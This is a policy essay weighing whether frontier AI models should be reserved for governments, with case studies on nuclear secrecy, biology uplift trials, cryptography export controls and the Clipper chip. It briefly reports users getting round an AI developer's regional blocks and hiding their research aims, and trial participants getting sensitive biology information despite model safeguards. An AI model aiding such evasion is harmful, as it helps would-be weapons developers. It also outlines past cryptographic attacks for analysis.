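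Companies off the list could still repair many flaws with public models, as the 2,100 repairs made with Opus 4.7 show. Mosk's lower estimates also suggest that Mythos added less than the headline figure implies. An excluded software maker loses the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best one it can still buy. In April that gap was large for difficult exploits and smaller for ordinary bugs. If governments kept each new model for themselves, software makers would always be checking their code with the previous generation of tools.

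## Capabilities against which there is no quick defence

The case for sharing a model that finds software flaws depends on how quickly those flaws can be fixed. A software maker can write a patch within days or weeks and send it to millions of computers at once. Nothing can stop a nuclear explosion, and a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer than a patch. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was faster than for any earlier vaccine.

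Slow repair shifts the advantage to attackers when everybody has the same tool. In the race to find one flaw, which used invented rates and a three-month patch delay, giving the tool only to defenders cut the risk from 51% to 11%. If the remedy takes ten years, by the same formula, giving the tool only to defenders cuts the risk from 82% to just 67%, and giving it to both sides raises the risk to almost 100%. If one successful attacker could also kill thousands or millions of people, there is a strong case for keeping the tool from nearly everyone. The few people who could use it to make vaccines could apply for access individually.

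### The vulnerable world argument

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the metal.

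In the form that bears most on AI, the argument has four premises.

1. If technology keeps advancing, someone will eventually find a way for one person or a small group to cause mass destruction.
2. In a large population, some people would use it, even at great cost to themselves.
3. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop all of them.
4. Secrecy, control of materials and the threat of punishment will not reliably stop them either.

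If such capabilities became available, civilisation would almost certainly suffer devastation unless states gained far greater powers to prevent attacks and some way to make every other state prevent them too. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

The first premise is the most speculative. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much destruction it can cause. Most cities would probably survive if five people with some skill needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation might last only a few years if the same team could spend that year making a germ that killed billions from a single release.

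The second premise rests mostly on arithmetic. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. At one in a million, a model with 100 million users would have about 100 such users. A group of 10,000 users picked at random would have about a 1% chance of including one. Most of the hundred would lack the skill, money or patience to do serious harm, but a capable model might supply some of the skill.

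A restriction would have to be nearly complete to reduce the risk much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could be anywhere from one to a thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the attackers then helps only if the number needed lies between half the original group and all of it, and the chance of that is log 2 / log 1000, or 10%. By the same reasoning, a restriction that shut out half of the dangerous users would reduce the risk only slightly, while one that shut out 999 in every thousand could remove most of it.

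The fourth premise makes the argument harder to use in support of state-only access. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", since other people will rediscover what a government hides. But a model on a developer's servers is more like an instrument that people can use without owning than like a secret. Bostrom suggests this arrangement for DNA synthesis, with a few closely monitored providers making DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. Applied to AI, this is a reason to prefer a monitored service, which private users could still have, to open weights.

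Critics can fairly object that the argument would justify almost any power a government asked for. Bostrom illustrates it with a society in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs monitor the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He admits that this system could protect a despot from rebellion, and that even building it for standby use would carry some of that risk.

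He replies that the argument gives one reason for such powers, not that it outweighs the reasons against them, and that it supports only the ability to stop acts that nearly everybody condemns. He adds that engineers could design the system to operate only when several independent bodies agree, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a cruder one begun in panic after an attack.

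The first reply is fair. The second limits what the power is meant for, but a camera that can see somebody building a bomb can also see a political meeting. The shared controls are only a proposal, and Bostrom leaves open how likely they are to work. So the harm a government might do to its own people counts against granting the power, even if all four premises are true. Restricting a model requires much less power than watching everyone, although enforcing a ban on copies of open-weight models could lead towards mass surveillance.

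### Secret from birth

Nuclear weapons are the main precedent for leaving a dangerous technology to states, and the secrecy around them began with scientists. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld papers that might have helped Nazi Germany. One contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding the paper may have changed the course of the German programme, but only because the Germans had made a mistake that the paper would have corrected.

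The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this practice into law. It put a civilian commission in charge and made the government the owner of all fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs need. It created a category called restricted data, which covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using it for power. As the government read the law, such information was secret from birth, so a physicist who worked it out without seeing an official document could not publish it unless the commission had released it. The act also cut Britain off from this information, though Britain had helped build the first bombs, and it tested its own in 1952. In 1954 Congress loosened the law so that private companies could run reactors under licence.

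In June 1946 the United States also presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous stage of atomic energy, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed. Bostrom notes that most scientists on the American bomb project favoured proposals of this kind, but that by then they had little say.

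The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Spies helped, but Bostrom reports that it would have needed only another year or two without them. Secrecy therefore delayed a determined rival state by a few years at most. The record with everyone else is far better. Only nine states now have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group or private person is believed ever to have had one.

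Scarce material probably explains more of that record than secrecy does. The basic science was public before the war, as Mark and Scher point out, but building a weapon required infrastructure. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb, although the Department of Energy had gone to court to stop it. Its readers still had no plutonium, and no private group is known to have built a hydrogen bomb since.

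State ownership did not always keep nuclear weapons in safe hands. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

### Whether chips are like plutonium

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. The comparison works quite well for training a frontier model, which takes huge numbers of advanced chips in data centres that are hard to hide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments that controlled this supply could delay a rival developer and would stop almost any terrorist group from training a frontier model.

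The comparison with nuclear weapons no longer holds once a model exists. Every bomb needs its own plutonium, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it.

Training also requires fewer chips over time. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant removes a barrier to making bombs. AI developers everywhere are doing the equivalent by improving algorithms, which lets them train an equally good model with fewer chips. Moonshot released Kimi K3 after years of American restrictions on chip exports to China.

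A government could also try to classify the algorithms, as the 1946 act did with nuclear research. Mark and Scher think American courts would presume this unconstitutional because it would stop researchers from publishing. They think courts would allow it only to counter a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, but would be more likely to uphold a system of government approval for model releases. Controlling chips can probably slow new developers for some years, but it does little about people who already have a trained model.

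### How much AI helps with biological weapons

Biological weapons require no ingredient as scarce as plutonium, so skill has been a larger part of the barrier to making them than it has for nuclear weapons. How dangerous a model is depends largely on how much of that skill it can supply.

Until recently, hardly anyone had run trials with people to test whether AI models help them acquire biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported such a trial by July 2025. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, which Anthropic chose for comparison because it is the easiest alternative to a model. Another group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The groups were very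 small, and people with a written plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the sets without AI, and the beginners with models beat them on three. However, only ten people answered the written questions and 47 did the programming tasks, and the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

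Beginners did much worse in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. The participants attempted tasks that imitated the steps of making a virus, without being taught how. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

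So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining these results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

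In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that only 29 people with models had used both the right materials and the right method for one task, and that 12 of them (41%) had completed it. The original data had suggested that 56 chose the right materials, which implied a success rate about half as high and made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle. The 29 may have been abler than the rest, so better advice might not have helped the others as much. But the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. The trial is therefore reassuring about mid-2025 models, but much less so about current ones.

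*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that lack of laboratory experience is weak protection in any case, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, based on the team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory work. AI may also reduce the need for expertise with software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could begin to operate specialised biological programs, and recommended testing whether the agents could design anything with them.

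Developers have become more worried in their assessments of their own models. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having dangerous capabilities related to known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, for new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the assessment of a later version, MCNAIR said it knew of no new automated test for that threshold since May and asked for independent risk assessments. Outside review is warranted when a safety judgment is close and the company making it sells the model.

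### The largest programmes belonged to states

The trials concentrate on beginners, but states have run the largest biological weapons programmes. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, killed people with sarin, a chemical weapon, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s are not known to have killed anyone.

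Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites an assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably still have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The company's September report on misuse described five biological cases. Users had got round its regional blocks and hidden the purpose of their research, according to McPhillips in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic itself said only that the work could support weapons development.

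States have built most of these weapons, and they would keep access to the model under a state-only restriction. An American restriction might keep it from hostile programmes for a while, but their governments could steal a model or develop their own. States have reasons for restraint that a lone fanatic lacks, because they can suffer retaliation and an epidemic could reach their own people. Restricting access to states therefore addresses the danger from individuals in Bostrom's second premise, but it does little about the danger from governments, which he treats separately.

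### Withholding a function and leaving the rest

A developer worried about biology can restrict that subject and leave the rest of the model available. Anthropic does this with a filter on Fable 5, which at launch diverted almost all biology requests, including everyday health questions, to a weaker model. An update in August cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

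The filter has to be broad because helpful and harmful research can look alike. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic therefore combines the filter with its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals versions of Claude with looser biology safeguards.

This arrangement suits biology better than computer security. Software has too many defenders to vet by hand, whereas people who develop vaccines and drugs mostly work for universities, companies and public laboratories that can vouch for them. A model that refuses to discuss virology is still fully useful to a hospital's computer staff, who would lose access to it if only states could use it.

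Filters can fail because a user can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. In its September report, Anthropic found no biological misuse of Fable or of Mythos-class models. But the report covered December to August, and Fable was available for only about two of those months.

Filters also work only while the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer of an open-weight model could instead leave dangerous biology out of the training data, but users could add it by training the model further. Even if they didn't, leaving it out might not be enough, as Anthropic's distillation experiments suggested. If the danger comes more from general scientific reasoning than from particular facts, removing the facts will achieve less, and the case for limiting who can use the whole model becomes stronger.

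Governments can also control the physical work an attack requires. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers. These measures apply whichever AI model an attacker uses, including an open one, without restricting who can use frontier AI. But they depend on suppliers in many countries applying them, and Bostrom expects them to cover only some of the possible dangers.

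## What export controls on cryptography did

Governments have tried before to keep a digital technology to themselves. Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, and until the 1970s most experts in it worked for governments. Unlike nuclear weapons, encryption tools require no scarce materials, and they can be copied as easily as any other software. The United States still tried for more than two decades to keep strong encryption from foreigners. It dropped most of the controls in 2000, and some of their later harms have since become known.

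### What GCHQ and the NSA kept secret

With older ciphers, two people have to share a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. A courier can deliver keys to an embassy, but that isn't practical for a shopper and a web store that have never dealt with each other. Public-key cryptography avoids the problem by giving the store two keys. The store publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other secret, since only that key can decrypt it.

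James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, had the idea for public-key cryptography in 1969 after reading a secret wartime paper from Bell Labs, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*. Two colleagues, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, worked out the mathematics in the early 1970s. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* recounts that GCHQ kept the work secret until December 1997, when it began putting six old papers online.

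By then people had been using public-key cryptography for years, because academics had reinvented it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with RSA, a method still in wide use. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The secrecy therefore delayed public access to the idea by about seven years, instead of the 28 it would have been if nobody else had thought of it.

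GCHQ also saw few uses for its invention. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier points out that the agency did not see it as a way to distribute keys and never thought of digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. People securing a military didn't have to secure business with strangers. An agency that keeps a discovery secret also loses the help of outsiders who might have seen uses it missed.

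The NSA's part in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) did the public more good. IBM designed this cipher in the 1970s for banks and civilian government offices, with advice from the NSA. In 1974 IBM's team discovered differential cryptanalysis, an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them and works out the key from how the results differ. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* reports, citing a later account by the DES designer Don Coppersmith, that the team built DES to resist the attack and then kept quiet about it for 18 years for reasons of national security. According to an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL, the journalist Steven Levy reports that the NSA had asked for the silence.

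Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990 in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. They used it to break a version of DES with eight rounds of scrambling in a few minutes on a personal computer. The real cipher has 16 rounds, and Coppersmith calculated in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that breaking it this way would take more than 1,000 terabytes of messages chosen by the attacker. DES had protected its users for 13 years against an attack they didn't know about. But differential cryptanalysis easily broke FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987.

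The NSA wanted DES to have one weakness, a short key. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES)* recounts that the key was cut to 56 bits, from 128 in an earlier IBM cipher, and that the cut caused distrust at the time. A declassified internal NSA history says that the agency had pressed for 48. The agency helped close off a mathematical shortcut that a clever outsider might have found, but favoured leaving DES open to a search of every key, which took a very large budget that the NSA could best afford.

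That advantage did not last. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

### Forty bits

US law treated encryption as a munition. A company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. Americans could use any encryption at home. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market exports quickly if they used one of two specified ciphers with a key of at most 40 bits.

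A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the search. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 ordinary workstations to search 100 billion keys an hour and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Trying all of them would have taken 11 hours. At the same rate, a full search would take 82 years for a 56-bit key and trillions of times the age of the universe for a 128-bit key, which American customers could already have.

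Before Goldberg, in August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez had taken eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser. A few months later, seven cryptographers and computer scientists estimated that a $400 programmable chip could find a 40-bit key in five hours, for eight cents a key. They recommended at least 75 bits for any new system, and 90 for information that had to stay secret for 20 years.

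The limit was meant for foreigners, but it weakened Americans' security too. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption to people who could show they were in the United States and one with weak encryption to everyone else. Many Americans took the weak version because it was easier to download. Foreigners who knew about the problem could get around it with Fortify, a free Australian program that turned the export version of Netscape into a 128-bit browser. So the controls worked best against people who used whatever software came with their computer.

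### How the controls ended

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules required a licence for code on a disk but did not cover printed matter. European volunteers later scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

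Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he too would need a licence. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that source code is speech, so requiring a licence before publication was unconstitutional. Two of three appeal judges agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The change gave Bernstein most of what he wanted, but his case left no binding precedent. Another appeals court ruled in 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the constitution protects source code as speech.

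In 1996, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the policy in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances and heard the agencies' classified case. The committee still concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that the public could debate the question properly without the classified material. It wanted the controls loosened step by step, starting with easy export of 56-bit DES, but did not call for abolishing them. The committee's conclusions are probably the best evidence against the claim that outsiders would have supported the limits if they had known what the agencies knew.

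In late 1996, President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys, which the administration had already sought with its Clipper chip. The administration dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000, companies could sell products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single review, and anyone could publish encryption source code after notifying the government.

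### Three attacks through the old weak modes

When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. In the 1990s, a website operator who wanted foreign visitors had to support the weak methods permitted for export alongside the strong ones. The legal reason for this disappeared in 2000, but much of the software kept supporting the weak methods.

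*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes FREAK, an attack by someone positioned between a browser and a server, perhaps on a café's wireless network. The attacker changes the browser's request for ordinary RSA into a request for the export version. A vulnerable site, such as the NSA's at the time, responds with a temporary 512-bit key. The browser should refuse a key it didn't request, but a bug made Apple's browser and several others accept it. An RSA key is the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds them can decrypt the traffic. Finding them for a 512-bit key took a supercomputer and hundreds of workstations in 1999, but cost about $100 in 2015.

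Logjam uses a similar trick on Diffie-Hellman, in which the browser and server agree on a key using a shared prime number. The attacker gets the server to use a 512-bit prime. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) showed that most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime. The researchers spent a week on that part, after which each connection took about a minute to break. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, they could reuse that week's work against most of them.

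The DROWN attack threatened even people whose browsers had no weak modes. In *DROWN* (2016), Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues recorded about 1,000 modern connections to a server, then used a protocol from 1995 to send altered pieces of them to that server or another with the same RSA key. The replies used 40-bit export encryption, and an attacker who broke it could learn enough to decrypt one of the recorded connections. Many websites had switched off the old protocol but shared a key with a mail server that still used it.

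| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Exposed when the attack became public |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | About $100 and several hours per server key | 26% of all HTTPS servers |
| Logjam, May 2015 | A week per prime, then about a minute per connection | 8.4% of the million most popular websites |
| DROWN, March 2016 | $440 and under eight hours per unlocked connection | 33% of all HTTPS servers |

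HTTPS encrypts web traffic to protect data such as passwords and card numbers. The percentages measure exposure, and there is no public evidence that criminals used any of the three attacks on a large scale. Export law is also only partly to blame. The weak modes existed because of it, but administrators and programmers could have removed them at any time after 2000, and the old protocol behind DROWN had other faults. Still, nobody who set the 40-bit limit in 1992 could have known that 24 years later it would put a third of the web's encrypted servers at risk, and especially the ordinary people who used them.

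### What the intelligence agencies gained

The National Research Council's committee accepted that the controls had slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, as intended. Weak foreign encryption presumably let the NSA read a great deal.

In a 1996 compromise, the software company Lotus got permission to export its Notes email program with 64-bit keys by encrypting 24 bits of each key so that only the NSA could read them. This left the agency 40 bits to search, compared with 64 for everyone else. The NSA probably would not have agreed if searching 40 bits had been difficult. The following year a Swedish newspaper reported that members of Sweden's parliament and thousands of tax officials were using the program, many without knowing about the arrangement.

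Adrian and colleagues suggested a more recent gain for spy agencies. They estimated that a government could prepare an attack on one common 1,024-bit prime in about a year, using special hardware costing a few hundred million dollars, and then eavesdrop on 18% of the million most popular encrypted websites. Attacking a second prime would let it eavesdrop on 66% of the private networks they had scanned. Leaked NSA documents about its attacks on such networks are consistent with the agency having done this, but don't prove it. The export limits had not imposed 1,024-bit primes, so this is stronger evidence of how useful outdated encryption is to a spy agency than of what the controls achieved.

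Nobody outside government can put a value on the intelligence gained from the export controls, because the intercepts and the decisions they changed are secret. Even someone with access to all of them would have to guess what the targets would have used if American products had offered strong encryption. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers. A careful government or drug cartel could have bought one. The controls would therefore have yielded the most intelligence from people who took no precautions, including careless officials of hostile states and the Swedish tax office. The harm to users is just as poorly measured, because people usually never find out that someone has copied and broken their encrypted messages.

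### How far the comparison with AI holds

Encryption mainly protects people. The police worried about it because it also hides criminals, but a stronger cipher, unlike a frontier model, doesn't help anyone break into a hospital's computers. Weakening exported encryption made its users easier to attack and took no weapon from anyone, whereas restricting Mythos kept a useful weapon from some attackers for a few months. The record of the 1990s therefore can't show that restricting AI is a mistake, though it is better evidence of how a restriction burdens the people who obey it.

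Encryption software is also much easier to build than a frontier AI model. An encryption algorithm fits on a page, and anyone with a computer could write a working version. In 1995, protesters wore T-shirts printed with RSA in a few lines of code. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips, so a government has a much better chance of delaying new developers than it had of stopping new encryption programs.

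Once a developer releases a model's weights, though, they spread as PGP did. Moonshot has already published Kimi K3, and an American order could not recall it. Distillation can copy even a hosted model, and in September 2026 the NSA (2026) and two other US agencies warned that Chinese companies were doing this on an industrial scale. Encryption did not have this problem, because reading a scrambled message doesn't teach anyone how to build the cipher.

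The developer of a hosted model can switch it off, which gives regulators an advantage they never had with encryption programs. The Commerce Department could never have recalled PGP, but in June it had Fable taken offline in an evening. A mistaken restriction on a hosted model is equally easy to lift, and Fable came back after 18 days. By contrast, a limit built into a product outlasts the rule that required it, so many servers still had 40-bit encryption 16 years after the law changed.

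AI restrictions could also do delayed harm. If most software makers had to check their code with weaker models for several years, they would ship flaws that a better model would have caught, and some of that code would run in pumps and power stations for 20 years. The harm per year of restriction should be smaller than under the export rules, because those rules required weak encryption, while these flaws would be accidental. But the harm would be harder to trace, because attackers would exploit different flaws rather than the same weak mode left over from the rules.

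In both cases, restrictions aimed at foreigners also affected Americans. American servers kept supporting weak encryption so that foreign visitors could connect, and Americans lost access to Fable because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Courts may help AI companies less than they helped Bernstein, who wanted to publish code that he had written and other programmers could read. Model weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote, and selling access to a running model is even less like publishing a text.

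### Weaknesses that AI found in 2026

AI is now good enough at cryptography to raise the old question about secrecy again. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a candidate for protecting signatures against future quantum computers. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, and that the model found it in about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew it from consideration as a US standard. Publication did not harm users because nobody was relying on HAWK yet.

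On 6 November, Google DeepMind announced two findings about RSA with 1,024-bit keys, a size that US standards no longer allow for new signatures. Its AI agents worked under human guidance, with help from the cryptographers Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé, who had both worked on Logjam.

The better-tested finding concerns forged signatures. A device that signs messages usually adds fixed filler, called padding, which makes forgery harder. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) explains that the padding stops helping once the attacker controls about half of the block being signed. The attacker can then forge a signature without learning the secret key, but must first get the device to sign about four billion chosen messages. Another group had carried out such a forgery in September, over five months. The agents repeated it on a simulated device in 3.2 days, using up to 300,000 processor cores, and cut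 the computing work from 1,380 core-years to 391. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) attributes most of that saving to better code and organisation, not new mathematics. DeepMind estimates that a new method is about 1,600 times better than the previous best for a harder kind of forgery, in which the attacker controls only 32 bytes, but has not run it on keys of realistic size.

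DeepMind's other finding would cut the computation needed to factor each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of about 30, after a large preparatory calculation shared by all the keys. Logjam exploited the same kind of saving. This method is also only theoretical, and the preparation takes about as much computation as breaking one key. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more, which nearly all current systems use, remain safe from both methods.

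DeepMind published two technical papers, so anyone can check the methods and see which systems are at risk. IBM's designers, by contrast, had kept differential cryptanalysis secret for 18 years. DeepMind's decision to publish was easy to justify because the keys were obsolete and users already had a replacement. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to help defenders most under those conditions.

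A month later the companies chose differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They are not publishing their methods, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that they named no algorithm. According to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026), the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief called the discovery new and valid and said it posed no immediate threat.

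This is more open than anything GCHQ or the NSA did in the 1970s. The public knows within months that a weakness exists and that the remedy is to move to the new post-quantum standards. These rest on different mathematics, and the companies say that the weaknesses don't affect them. There is a decent case for withholding the rest, because replacing encryption takes years and a published attack would work throughout. If the weakness lies in the mathematics, no patch can repair the old algorithm.

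But a hospital that can't replace everything at once doesn't know what to replace first, and official advice has been confusing. On 2 December the NSA warned of a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint statement it issued with two other agencies the same day said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's guidance told operators of the most sensitive government systems to remove several common methods without saying whether anyone had broken them. Rumours were already circulating at the end of November, when Germany's cyber security agency was examining claims that somebody had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). The joint statement doesn't rule out that US agencies will use the weaknesses to read foreign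 traffic in the meantime.

Secrecy also delays outsiders for less time than it used to. Outsiders took about seven years to reinvent public-key cryptography and 16 to rediscover differential cryptanalysis. In 2026 two companies made their discoveries within a few months of each other. They may have found different weaknesses, and their models and methods are probably alike, so this doesn't prove that a third group is close. The companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. An order that President Trump signed in June gives US government agencies until 2035.

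## What happened to access reserved for governments

Any eavesdropper with enough computers could break weak export encryption. A more careful plan would keep the encryption strong and give the government one extra key. This is a form of exceptional access, a built-in way for a government to read data that encryption would otherwise protect. The aim is a weakness that only the NSA can use, which the agency calls NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

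Restricting frontier AI to states depends on legitimate authorities being able to keep a dangerous capability to themselves. They fail if outsiders get in, or if people with permission use the capability for other purposes. Governments have been testing whether such control is possible since at least 1993, through access reserved for them in telephones, phone exchanges and network equipment.

### The Clipper chip

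In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls. The government worried that criminals would buy it, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative called the Clipper chip. AT&T recalled its first model and put the chip in a new one. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

Every Clipper chip had its own secret key. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, two agencies would each hold a share of that key, and neither share worked alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum. An agent with legal authority would record the call and the block, look up the serial number, collect the two shares and decrypt the conversation.

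To stop users from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one. But the receiving chip didn't have the sender's secret key, so it could only test the checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. Blaze experimented with a card from the NSA that contained a closely related chip, and found that a user could feed it made-up blocks until one passed, which took about 65,536 tries. The user could then use the NSA's strong encryption with a block that was useless to the police.

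NIST replied in 1994 that government researchers had known the feature could be defeated and had accepted this because doing so took substantial time and trouble. That reasoning is reasonable for careless criminals, but less so for the spies and organised gangs the government most wanted to listen to.

Clipper's flaw locked the government out, and there is no sign that anyone stole the escrowed keys. Too few people used the scheme to test whether the two agencies could have protected the keys. AT&T made the only full product with the chip, and it cost over $1,000 when software could encrypt data almost for free.

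### The Greek prime minister's phone

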